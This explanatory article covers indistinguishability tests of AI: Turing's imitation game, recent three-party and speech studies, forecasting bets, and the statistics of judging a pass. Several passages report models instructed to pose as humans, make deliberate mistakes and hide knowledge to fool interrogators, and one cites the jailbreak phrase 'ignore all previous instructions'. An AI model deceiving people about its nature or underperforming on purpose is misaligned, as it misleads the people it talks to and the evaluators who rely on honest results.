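# Indistinguishability from human output as a test of AI capability

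## What an indistinguishability test is and what it is used to show

In an indistinguishability test, a judge sees work from a machine and work from a person and tries to say which is which. If the judge does no better than chance, the machine's work is indistinguishable from the person's, at least for that judge and that amount of work. The best-known example is the Turing test, a typed conversation in which a computer pretends to be a person. Researchers have used the same design with news articles and short written answers, and it would work equally well for chess moves. Some people take a pass as a sign of thought, and others take it as a sign of skill at a particular job. A few forecasters have used it to estimate when AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

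### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one in less ambiguous words. He began with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, to find out which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't recognize the players by voice. Turing then let a machine take the man's place and asked instead whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

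Turing's original measure was how often interrogators err when they try to tell a man from a woman. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man as the machine's human opponent. In the version most people now know, called the three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine at the same time and must say which is the human.

The typed channel separates intellect from body, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and Turing's specimen questions from 1950 include a request for a sonnet, a chess position and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. The sample answer to the sum, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing also remarked that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, so one programmed for the game would make deliberate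 mistakes, which means that success in the game is not a direct measure of skill at arithmetic.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. In 1952, however, he expected a machine to need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted test, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

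According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the five minutes and the 70 per cent in Turing's 1950 forecast were part of his guess about the end of the century, and anyone who runs the test can set them differently. Some accounts nevertheless treat these numbers as the pass mark. Researchers have since reported passes under stricter rules than those in the forecast, including one in a three-party test described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

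### The parts of a test

Every indistinguishability test needs a machine source, a human reference sample (the human work that the judge compares with the machine's), a judge, an amount of output and a criterion for passing. Turing specified most of these in a one-sentence forecast. In a modern counterpart, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), people and two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then read a story with one human answer and one machine answer, and had to pick out the human's or, in a second version of the task, the machine's.

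| Part | Turing's forecast | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine source | A digital computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage | GPT-4 or GPT-5 |
| Human reference sample | The replies of the human player | Participants' answers about the same stories |
| Judge | An average interrogator | Human participants, or the GPT models themselves |
| Amount of output | Five minutes of typed conversation | One answer from each source |
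| Criterion | At most 70 per cent correct identifications | Whether judges do better than chance |

A change in any row can change the result. The machine source includes any instructions users give the model, since one model can write in many styles. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the human player's age or command of the language makes the machine's task harder or easier. A longer sample gives the judge more chances to notice a mistake, so a machine could pass a five-minute test but fail an hour-long one.

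The number of players a judge questions also matters. In 1952 Turing described a variant in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, and he saw that jurors who feared embarrassment might answer "machine" every time. No machine would ever fool such a juror, even though the juror would not have distinguished machines from humans. The three-party form prevents this because exactly one of the two players is human, so the judge cannot call both of them machines.

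Scholars still argue about the criterion. Some adopt the 70 per cent of Turing's forecast, some require the machine to persuade the judge more often than chance, and some go back to the error rate in the game with the man and the woman. The choice can decide the verdict. In a 2014 competition a program named Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges, and there were claims that it had passed the Turing test. Judges who are right 67 per cent of the time do fall within Turing's 70 per cent. They are also well above the 50 per cent that guessing would give them, so by the standard of chance the program failed. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the trial was too small to be reliable in any case.)

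A claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a human can be checked only if it specifies the judge and the amount of output.

### Why a language model's output is a random sample

The machine in most recent tests is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word. After the words "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and divide the remaining 0.05 among thousands of other tokens. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on very large amounts of human writing. To produce text, the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

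Because each token depends only on the text before it, the probability of a whole passage is a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". If the three tokens of a short reply had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reply would have probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Every possible text has such a probability, and together these probabilities form a distribution. Each text the model writes is one random draw from that distribution.

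A statistician can treat a collection of human texts as draws from an unknown distribution, which reflects who was writing, on what subject and in what mood. Nobody can write down the probabilities for human authors, but this idealisation is useful because it turns the judge's task into the statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to tell machine text from human text. The distributions of human and machine text may overlap so closely that a text holds almost no information about its source, in which case no judge could succeed. Or the information may be there and the judge may miss it. The machine passes in both cases, but we learn much about it only in the first. In their experiment, the human judges did far worse than a simple statistical program had done with the same kind of texts,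 so a better judge would have avoided at least some of their errors.

### From a pass to transformative effects

Those who use indistinguishability to forecast the effects of AI rely on a chain of three claims:

1. This judge cannot tell the system's output from human output.
2. So the system is as competent as those humans at the task.
3. So the system could have transformative effects.

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) state this chain of reasoning unusually explicitly. They call it a fundamental assumption of their approach that "indistinguishability implies competence". In the extreme case, they argue, if nobody could possibly detect a difference between a model's behaviour and a human's on some task, the model could almost certainly take over the task. As a more everyday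 example, they consider a model that writes long, original programs resembling those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they run. They argue that it is hard to deny such a model has learnt to program, at least in a functional sense.

The example is persuasive largely because of the words "every relevant respect". One relevant respect is whether the programs run, which a judge who only reads the code may not check. If the judge can't tell the system's output from a human's, we can conclude that the system is competent only by assuming that incompetence would show in the output and that this judge would notice it.

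Inferring large effects from competence requires a separate argument, because machines could take over many tasks without much consequence. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats producing scientific work that a human judge cannot tell from the real thing as a strong candidate for a transformative task, on the grounds that cheap automation of research would probably speed up economic growth considerably.

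"Transformative AI" is a term with a short history. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was giving background to a plan of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Since the rough definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which a system meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

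- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of total wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

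Epoch AI uses a narrower version, AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Under that condition, a system can be transformative before anyone has put it to wide use, which is why the last claim in the chain is about what a system could do. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. A forecast in that weaker sense would be much easier to fulfil.

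### Sufficient evidence, but not necessary evidence

Passing the test is meant to be enough to establish competence, but a competent machine need not pass. Turing made this clear in answering an objection he raised himself. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. A capable machine could also fail because it was honest, since a program that refused to lie would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

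The board game Go provides the clearest real case. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In the second game it played Move 37, which it calculated that a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. A Go professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that "no experienced human player would ever have played it". The move would have greatly helped an expert identify the machine, and it also helped AlphaGo win the game.

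A later version of AlphaGo also shows that a program can resemble human players less and play much better. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained entirely on games against itself, and a second network with the same architecture, which trained to predict the moves of human experts. The second network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was defeating it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

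A system that fails the test may therefore still be competent. For the same reason, Barnett and Besiroglu, who use Go as their example, treat the difficulty of copying human behaviour as an upper bound on the difficulty of matching human performance. Developers may find an easier route that involves no imitation, as they did with self-play in Go.

How much a pass establishes is more contentious. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* notes that many philosophers reject the claim that a pass is sufficient, in the sense that no incompetent machine could ever pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a weaker reading, on which a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent, and raises it more when the questioning is long, the players and the interrogator are skilled, and the machine succeeds in many separate games.

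### Who or what can judge

Lay judges are ordinary members of the public, such as the 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), who could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. Expert judges know the subject or have long experience of machine text. In the same study, people who reported more knowledge of the field judged more accurately. A classifier is a statistical program that learns from labelled examples which features separate the two sources. Zhao and colleagues built one that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. An AI model can also judge by reading the texts and giving a verdict, as a person would. The ideal judge exists only in mathematics. It knows the exact probability that each source gives to every possible output, so no other judge can do better. If it could only guess, the two sources would have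 to have identical distributions of outputs.

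## Choosing the human comparison, the task and the length of the test

Before recruiting judges, a test's designer has to decide which people to compare the machine with, what the judges will see, how long the test will last and what instructions to give the machine.

### Which people

Researchers often compare the machine with whoever is easy to recruit. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) recruited participants at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and gave them course credit or a ten-dollar voucher. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the same university. A pass would have shown only that it could chat like a student.

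People who take part for a small fee may also write faster and less carefully than they would at work, so a machine that matches their answers may only have matched hurried work. To learn whether a machine could replace a professional, researchers have to compare it with professionals who have their usual time, tools and reasons to do well.

A program's developers can also influence the comparison through the character they give it. The developers of Eugene Goostman, which fooled a third of its judges in 2014, presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whom people would expect to know less than an adult. Temtsin and colleagues note that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

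The test at the other extreme compares the machine with leading scientists. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (2003) complained that Turing's judge has to combine many dimensions of intelligence into one verdict. A machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories would fail if it handled ordinary language badly. Feigenbaum had spent decades on expert systems, programs that hold specialist knowledge of a single field. Some of them performed at a world-class level, and by his account none would have passed Turing's test.

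He therefore proposed testing depth of reasoning rather than breadth. The organisers pick three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the human player and the judge are both members of the US National Academies. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then tries to identify the computer. The organisers may let everyone use the stylised jargon of the field, so that a weak command of everyday English doesn't decide the result. They can also repeat the game with different pairs of Academy members.

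The machine wins if the judge in just one of the three fields can't reliably tell it from the scientist. This rule is generous because the other two judges might identify the machine every time. The result also depends on the number of games. A judge who only guesses has about a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five games right, so four correct answers don't yet show that a judge can tell the players apart. With so few games, a machine could win simply because the judge didn't play enough of them to demonstrate that ability.

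Even so, a pass in a long series of these games would be much stronger evidence of expertise than a pass against students, because the judge could recognise a wrong answer and would know which questions are hard. It would provide almost no evidence about the machine's abilities outside that field.

### What the judge sees

The simplest test shows the judge a finished text, so the judge can use only the evidence that happens to be in it. Suppose a machine gives a telltale answer to one question in a hundred. A judge who reads its answers to ten randomly chosen questions has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. A judge who can ask questions, and who suspects where the weakness lies, may find it with the first. The judge can also ask follow-up questions, which can show whether the player understood an earlier answer or can keep a story consistent.

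Rules that restrict questioning remove much of this advantage. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, at first let jurors ask about only one topic, which the hidden partner chose. Programmers could therefore prepare their chatbots for that topic alone.

When questions have right answers, as with the short stories in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the designer also has to decide what to do with wrong answers. If the machine is right more often than people are, a judge may identify it by its accuracy rather than its writing. To test style alone, researchers can remove wrong answers from both samples or pair each machine answer with a human answer that earned the same mark. A pass then shows that the machine writes like a person when both are right (or equally wrong), but not that it is right as often as people are, because the researchers have removed that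 difference.

A judge could also look at the whole course of a piece of work, including the questions someone asked at the start, the sources they consulted and the drafts they threw away. This could reveal many more differences between human and AI work. Some of these differences, such as typing speed or working hours, have little to do with competence, and the test's designer may want to hide them.

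### A test in speech

The channel alone can determine the result of the test. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude available in 2025. Twenty-eight volunteers talked to the systems in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people then listened to recordings in English or Chinese and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine, making 2,968 judgments.

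None of the systems passed. Listeners judged them human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, but judged real people human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

The design favored the systems in several ways. Listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions. Li and colleagues discarded dialogues in which a system revealed what it was, and they dropped many human dialogues in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not yet do so. They also evened out the pauses and the volume. The systems still failed, so an unfairly strict test is unlikely to explain the result.

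The systems fell short mainly in how they sounded rather than in what they said, so a transcript would have hidden much of the evidence. Raters scored each dialogue on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said, but they did much worse on rhythm, stress, hesitation and emotion, and they agreed and apologised too much. The researchers also had speech synthesisers read out scripts, some of them only slightly altered from real human conversations. Listeners took these recordings for human less often than genuine ones, which suggests that people can detect an artificial voice even when the words are nearly a person's own.

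The study's pass mark was 50 per cent, but because listeners judged one recording at a time, a system could pass and still be distinguishable from people. A system that English listeners judged human 60 per cent of the time would pass, yet with equal numbers of human and machine recordings, listeners would correctly judge 87 per cent of the human recordings and 40 per cent of the machine recordings, or 63.5 per cent overall. The rate at which listeners judged real people human is a better comparison, and the nine systems were far below that as well.

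Listeners who were most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. Gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that tests may become harder to pass as the public gets used to AI. If so, passes achieved five years apart would not be equivalent, even under identical rules.

### How long the test lasts

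When language models began to pass five-minute tests, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, that fooling people briefly doesn't mean a model could fool a trained judge for hours. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, and only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes. In one set of games, interrogators questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo for about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 identified the machine. In the other set, modelled on Turing's original game, a man pretended to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators identified him.

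The experiment can't establish whether the extra time helped interrogators identify the machine, because the model was also older than those that had passed in five minutes and had different instructions. Longer games did not produce more correct answers, but time may still have helped, since interrogators stopped when they felt ready and those with an easy case could stop early. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign different limits at random.

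Two well-known forecasts depend on two-hour tests. In one of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories. A person whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even an external computer, doesn't count as human. Today that rule would stop a foil from asking a chatbot for help.

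The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

The first condition is weaker than it looks. If each judge labels exactly one candidate a machine, a judge who guesses will identify the computer a quarter of the time. Even if each judge identified it half the time, independently of the others, the computer would still have an even chance of fooling at least two of the three. The ranking condition is stricter, because a computer that two judges rank last has a median rank of 1 and cannot pass. A computer ranked 3, 2 and 2 has a median of 2 and passes only if two of the foils have a median of 2 or lower.

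The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that a computer would pass before 2030 at 85 per cent. They were answering a question that Barnett (2020) had posted.

The second forecast also comes from Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Epoch article that linked indistinguishability to competence. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters when a system would first meet four conditions. Manifold's prediction market of the same title reproduces the conditions in full. The first is to reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the computer. One successful demonstration is enough if the site's administrators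 think the test was well designed.

The same system must also be able to do the following:

- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions when it has suitable robotic equipment;
- answer a large set of questions from many fields with at least 75 per cent accuracy in every field and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

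It must be a single system that can, for example, explain its own answers, so developers can't bundle four specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the conditions, or when a committee of Barnett and two AI experts decides by majority. In October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was October 2033. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, the question was still open and the estimate had moved to September 2032.

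These conditions describe the model car in detail but don't specify who the judges and human participants are, or how many judges the machine has to fool. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is more exact. It requires every judge and every human participant to have an expert understanding of current AI and of the ways it fails, and to try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human participants.

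That last number is surprisingly lenient. With five human participants, the machine needs only half the judges to rank it as more human than at least one of the five. It would still pass if the other half all ranked it last, although only one judge in six would do so by guessing. The test therefore requires judges who are harder to fool than Kurzweil and Kapor's rules require, but it sets a lower passing mark for the machine. In October 2025, forecasters expected a pass in May 2029, more than four years before the date they gave for the four-part question.

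### What the machine is told to do

A machine that tries to pass as a person has a different task from one that tries to do good work. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in at most two sentences, wait before replying, make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. They also rejected any chatbot that admitted to being one. These instructions suit the imitation game but would make almost any other work worse. Ben Bergen co-wrote the study in which language models passed a three-party test after being told to adopt a human character. He told UC San Diego that the test is "increasingly" a measure of humanlikeness.

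The two tasks conflict most when the machine is very good, as with AlphaGo's Move 37. Feigenbaum expected an ultra-intelligent computer to be easy to tell from an elite scientist, because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University research centre, summarises an article in *Science* that argues against asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. That may be right for measuring general progress, but someone who wants to know whether a machine could take over a particular job still needs a test designed to compare it with the people who do that job.

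### Three tests of a legal memo

Suppose a company asks a lawyer for a memo on whether it can stop a former employee from working for a competitor.

In the easiest test, law students write memos for a fee, a machine instructed to sound like a student writes another, and members of the public try to identify the machine's memo. A pass would show that the machine can write a memo that looks like a student's to people who don't read memos, but the cases it cites might not exist.

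A harder test, based on Feigenbaum's, uses a specialist in employment law as the human player and has another specialist question both players about their memos for two hours. The judge can change the facts, ask for the best case on the other side, or ask why a particular precedent applies. The judge would probably catch any invented cases. A pass would be good evidence that the machine can reason about this area of law as well as the specialist can, at least on the points the judge raised. But it would not show that the machine could have found the important facts itself, since both players received them.

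In the third test, both players start with the client's disorganised files and have a week. A senior lawyer sees their questions to the client, their research, their drafts and their final memos, with timestamps removed. The machine is told to serve the client and not to try to seem human. If the senior lawyer still can't tell which is which, the machine has handled the whole assignment much as the specialist did, including deciding what to look for. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to showing that the machine could do the job. It is also the one an excellent machine is most likely to fail, perhaps because it read every document in the files, which no lawyer would have had time to do. To find out whether the machine's memo was better, the company would need a different test, in which the senior lawyer grades both memos without knowing who wrote them.

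## Running the test with human judges

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the witness, the human whom the interrogator compares with the machine. The interrogator exchanged messages with the witness and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human, how confident they were and why.

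The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation contained only eight messages, so most interrogators reached their verdict after about four replies from each witness.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included facts that the human witnesses would know, such as recent news and, in the students' games, the psychology courses on offer. The longer set added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose these models and this persona after trying seven models and five sets of instructions, so their results describe the best combination they had found rather than the behaviour of an ordinary chatbot.

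They also entered two weaker opponents, GPT-4o with the short instructions and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that answers by applying hand-written rules.

A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human:

| Machine | Students | Paid participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 games | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
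| Llama without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Since five minutes may be too short to find a machine's weaknesses, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, who had to play for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent) and Llama won 84 of 151 (56 per cent), while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

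The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Llama won 65 per cent of its five-minute games against Prolific participants, but 56 per cent of the longer games. Within the five-minute games, interrogators who took longer over Llama also identified it more often. But different people played the longer games, and the drop in Llama's win rate could easily be due to chance.

### ELIZA as a control

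If interrogators guessed, every machine would win about half its games and seem to pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. It won far fewer than half its games, so the interrogators cannot all have been guessing.

Judges may still have guessed in some games. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games. It would have got the same score if judges had guessed in 46 per cent of the games, been wrong in half of those, and recognised it in all the others. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent, so the same amount of guessing would hide part of any difference between a better model and a person. ELIZA's poor score shows that the judges noticed crude failures, but they might have missed subtle ones.

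Guessing probably explains only some of ELIZA's wins. Many interrogators who chose it said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. They expected a machine to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, didn't match that expectation.

### How many games it takes to show a pass

Under Jones and Bergen's criterion, a machine passes if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance, meaning that guessing could plausibly explain their successes. A machine can meet this criterion because it closely resembles people or because the researchers ran too few games to detect the difference.

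Llama's games with students show the difficulty. With the persona it won 49 of 108, or 45.4 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much a win rate varies by luck from one set of games to the next, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) ≈ 0.048

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, here from about 36 to 55 per cent. Llama passed because this interval includes 50 per cent. But it also includes 40 per cent, a win rate at which the students would pick the real human in three games out of five. The 108 games are too few to distinguish between these two rates.

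Passing is easier still with fewer games. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the author and the system, and identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that this result is not distinguishable from chance, because guessing would produce at least 13 correct answers about 13 per cent of the time. By the usual standard, judges would need 15 correct answers out of 20 to show that they can do better than guessing. Judges whose true accuracy was 65 per cent would reach 15 only about a quarter of the time, so the machine would "pass" about three quarters of the time.

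To support a claim of equality, researchers have to choose a margin, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then show that the win rate lies within it. With a margin of five points, they must rule out both a win rate of 45 per cent or less and a win rate of 55 per cent or more. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests". Suppose the researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of error in each test and want an 80 per cent chance of success if the true win rate is exactly 50 per cent. They then need

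n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 857 games

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk of error, and the 1.282 to the 80 per cent chance of success. With 857 games, the machine would have to win between about 47.8 and 52.2 per cent of them to pass. No machine in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games played more than 254. A margin of ten points would require only about 215 games, but researchers could then call a machine equal to a person even if judges were right almost 60 per cent of the time.

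It takes far fewer games to show that a machine fails. Temtsin and colleagues needed only 37 for GPT-4-Turbo, but the same number was too small to support another of their conclusions. When a man pretended to be a woman, the interrogators' accuracy did not differ significantly from 50 per cent, so the researchers suggested that later experimenters could skip these games and use chance as the pass mark. The interrogators were right in 16 of these 37 games, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 29 to 59 per cent, so their true accuracy could be well away from chance.

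### When judges prefer the machine

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent with the persona is too far from 50 per cent to be due to chance. It easily passed by Turing's criterion, since the interrogators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. But a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so the conversations contained evidence about which witness was the machine. The interrogators reacted to that evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 therefore failed by a strict standard of indistinguishability, under which the conversations would contain no such evidence.

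Nobody told the interrogators after each round whether they had been right, so they could not know that they should reverse their verdicts. With feedback, they might have learned to distrust the witness who seemed more human.

Jones and Bergen anticipate this objection and reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one human witness might regularly beat another because of personality or writing style. A machine that beats most people could then be compared to an unusually convincing person. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 stayed within the human range, but it means giving up the claim that judges could not tell the model from the people it played against. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had played introverted teenagers who use slang.

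An average close to 50 per cent can also hide differences between groups of judges. Llama's overall win rate was 56 per cent, but it was 45 per cent among students and 65 per cent among paid participants. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons. The paid participants chose Llama over real people significantly more often than chance, so they could distinguish the two in the strict sense. The students' result was inconclusive.

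Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with the human witnesses, and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The students were also more accurate with almost every type of question, including questions unrelated to the university. But the groups also had different human witnesses, and some of the machine's instructions differed, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the judges.

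### What judges ask and what they rely on

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks for sonnets, sums and chess moves. Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many wrote only that they had a feeling. People who judge longer texts also use surface clues. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications of moral and other choices, and length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected their guesses about who had written each one. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time.

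Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models had learned from so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind.

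Interrogators were also more often right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. A modern model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to pass, just as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

A later test with a newer model, this time in Finnish, found similar habits among judges. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. They had predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of the 36 judges asked a person and the model at least three questions, with no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

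The model passed by the researchers' criterion, but the sample was small. Excluding the undecided cases, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent.

Segersven and Henttonen also asked judges to give a provisional verdict after every question and explain it, which produced 178 explanations. They scored each type of clue by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. Scores range from −1, if every verdict was wrong, to 1, if every verdict was right.

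| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |

Half the judges started with language, the clue that misled them most. To illustrate the mistake, the researchers describe a judge who asked what advice each respondent would give their ten-year-old self. The judge chose the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, which the researchers translate as "gonna".

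Personal questions helped judges slightly in Finland but not in California, so questions that work in one test may not work in another. But in both experiments, judges did best when they used what they knew about language models, although the Finnish result is based on only 24 verdicts and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The Finnish test also gives evidence about how much help a model needs to seem human. After the American experiments, Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear humanlike but might be less able to work out how to do so on their own. Segersven and Henttonen gave their model the description of the game that human participants received and asked it to write its own instructions. The model passed with those instructions and only one addition from the researchers, a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a possible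 clue.

Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. They mean that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. This would explain how a machine can beat real people, who have no special reason to match a stranger's expectations. It also means that results may change as people's ideas about AI change, even if the machines stay the same.

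They deny that the models won only through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary, because each win required the machine to seem more human than an actual person. That is a real achievement, but most conversations were a few lines of small talk, in which slang and a believable personality may have been enough. These games provide little evidence about whether a humanlike machine is also competent, because so few interrogators asked anything difficult.

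### Earlier tests

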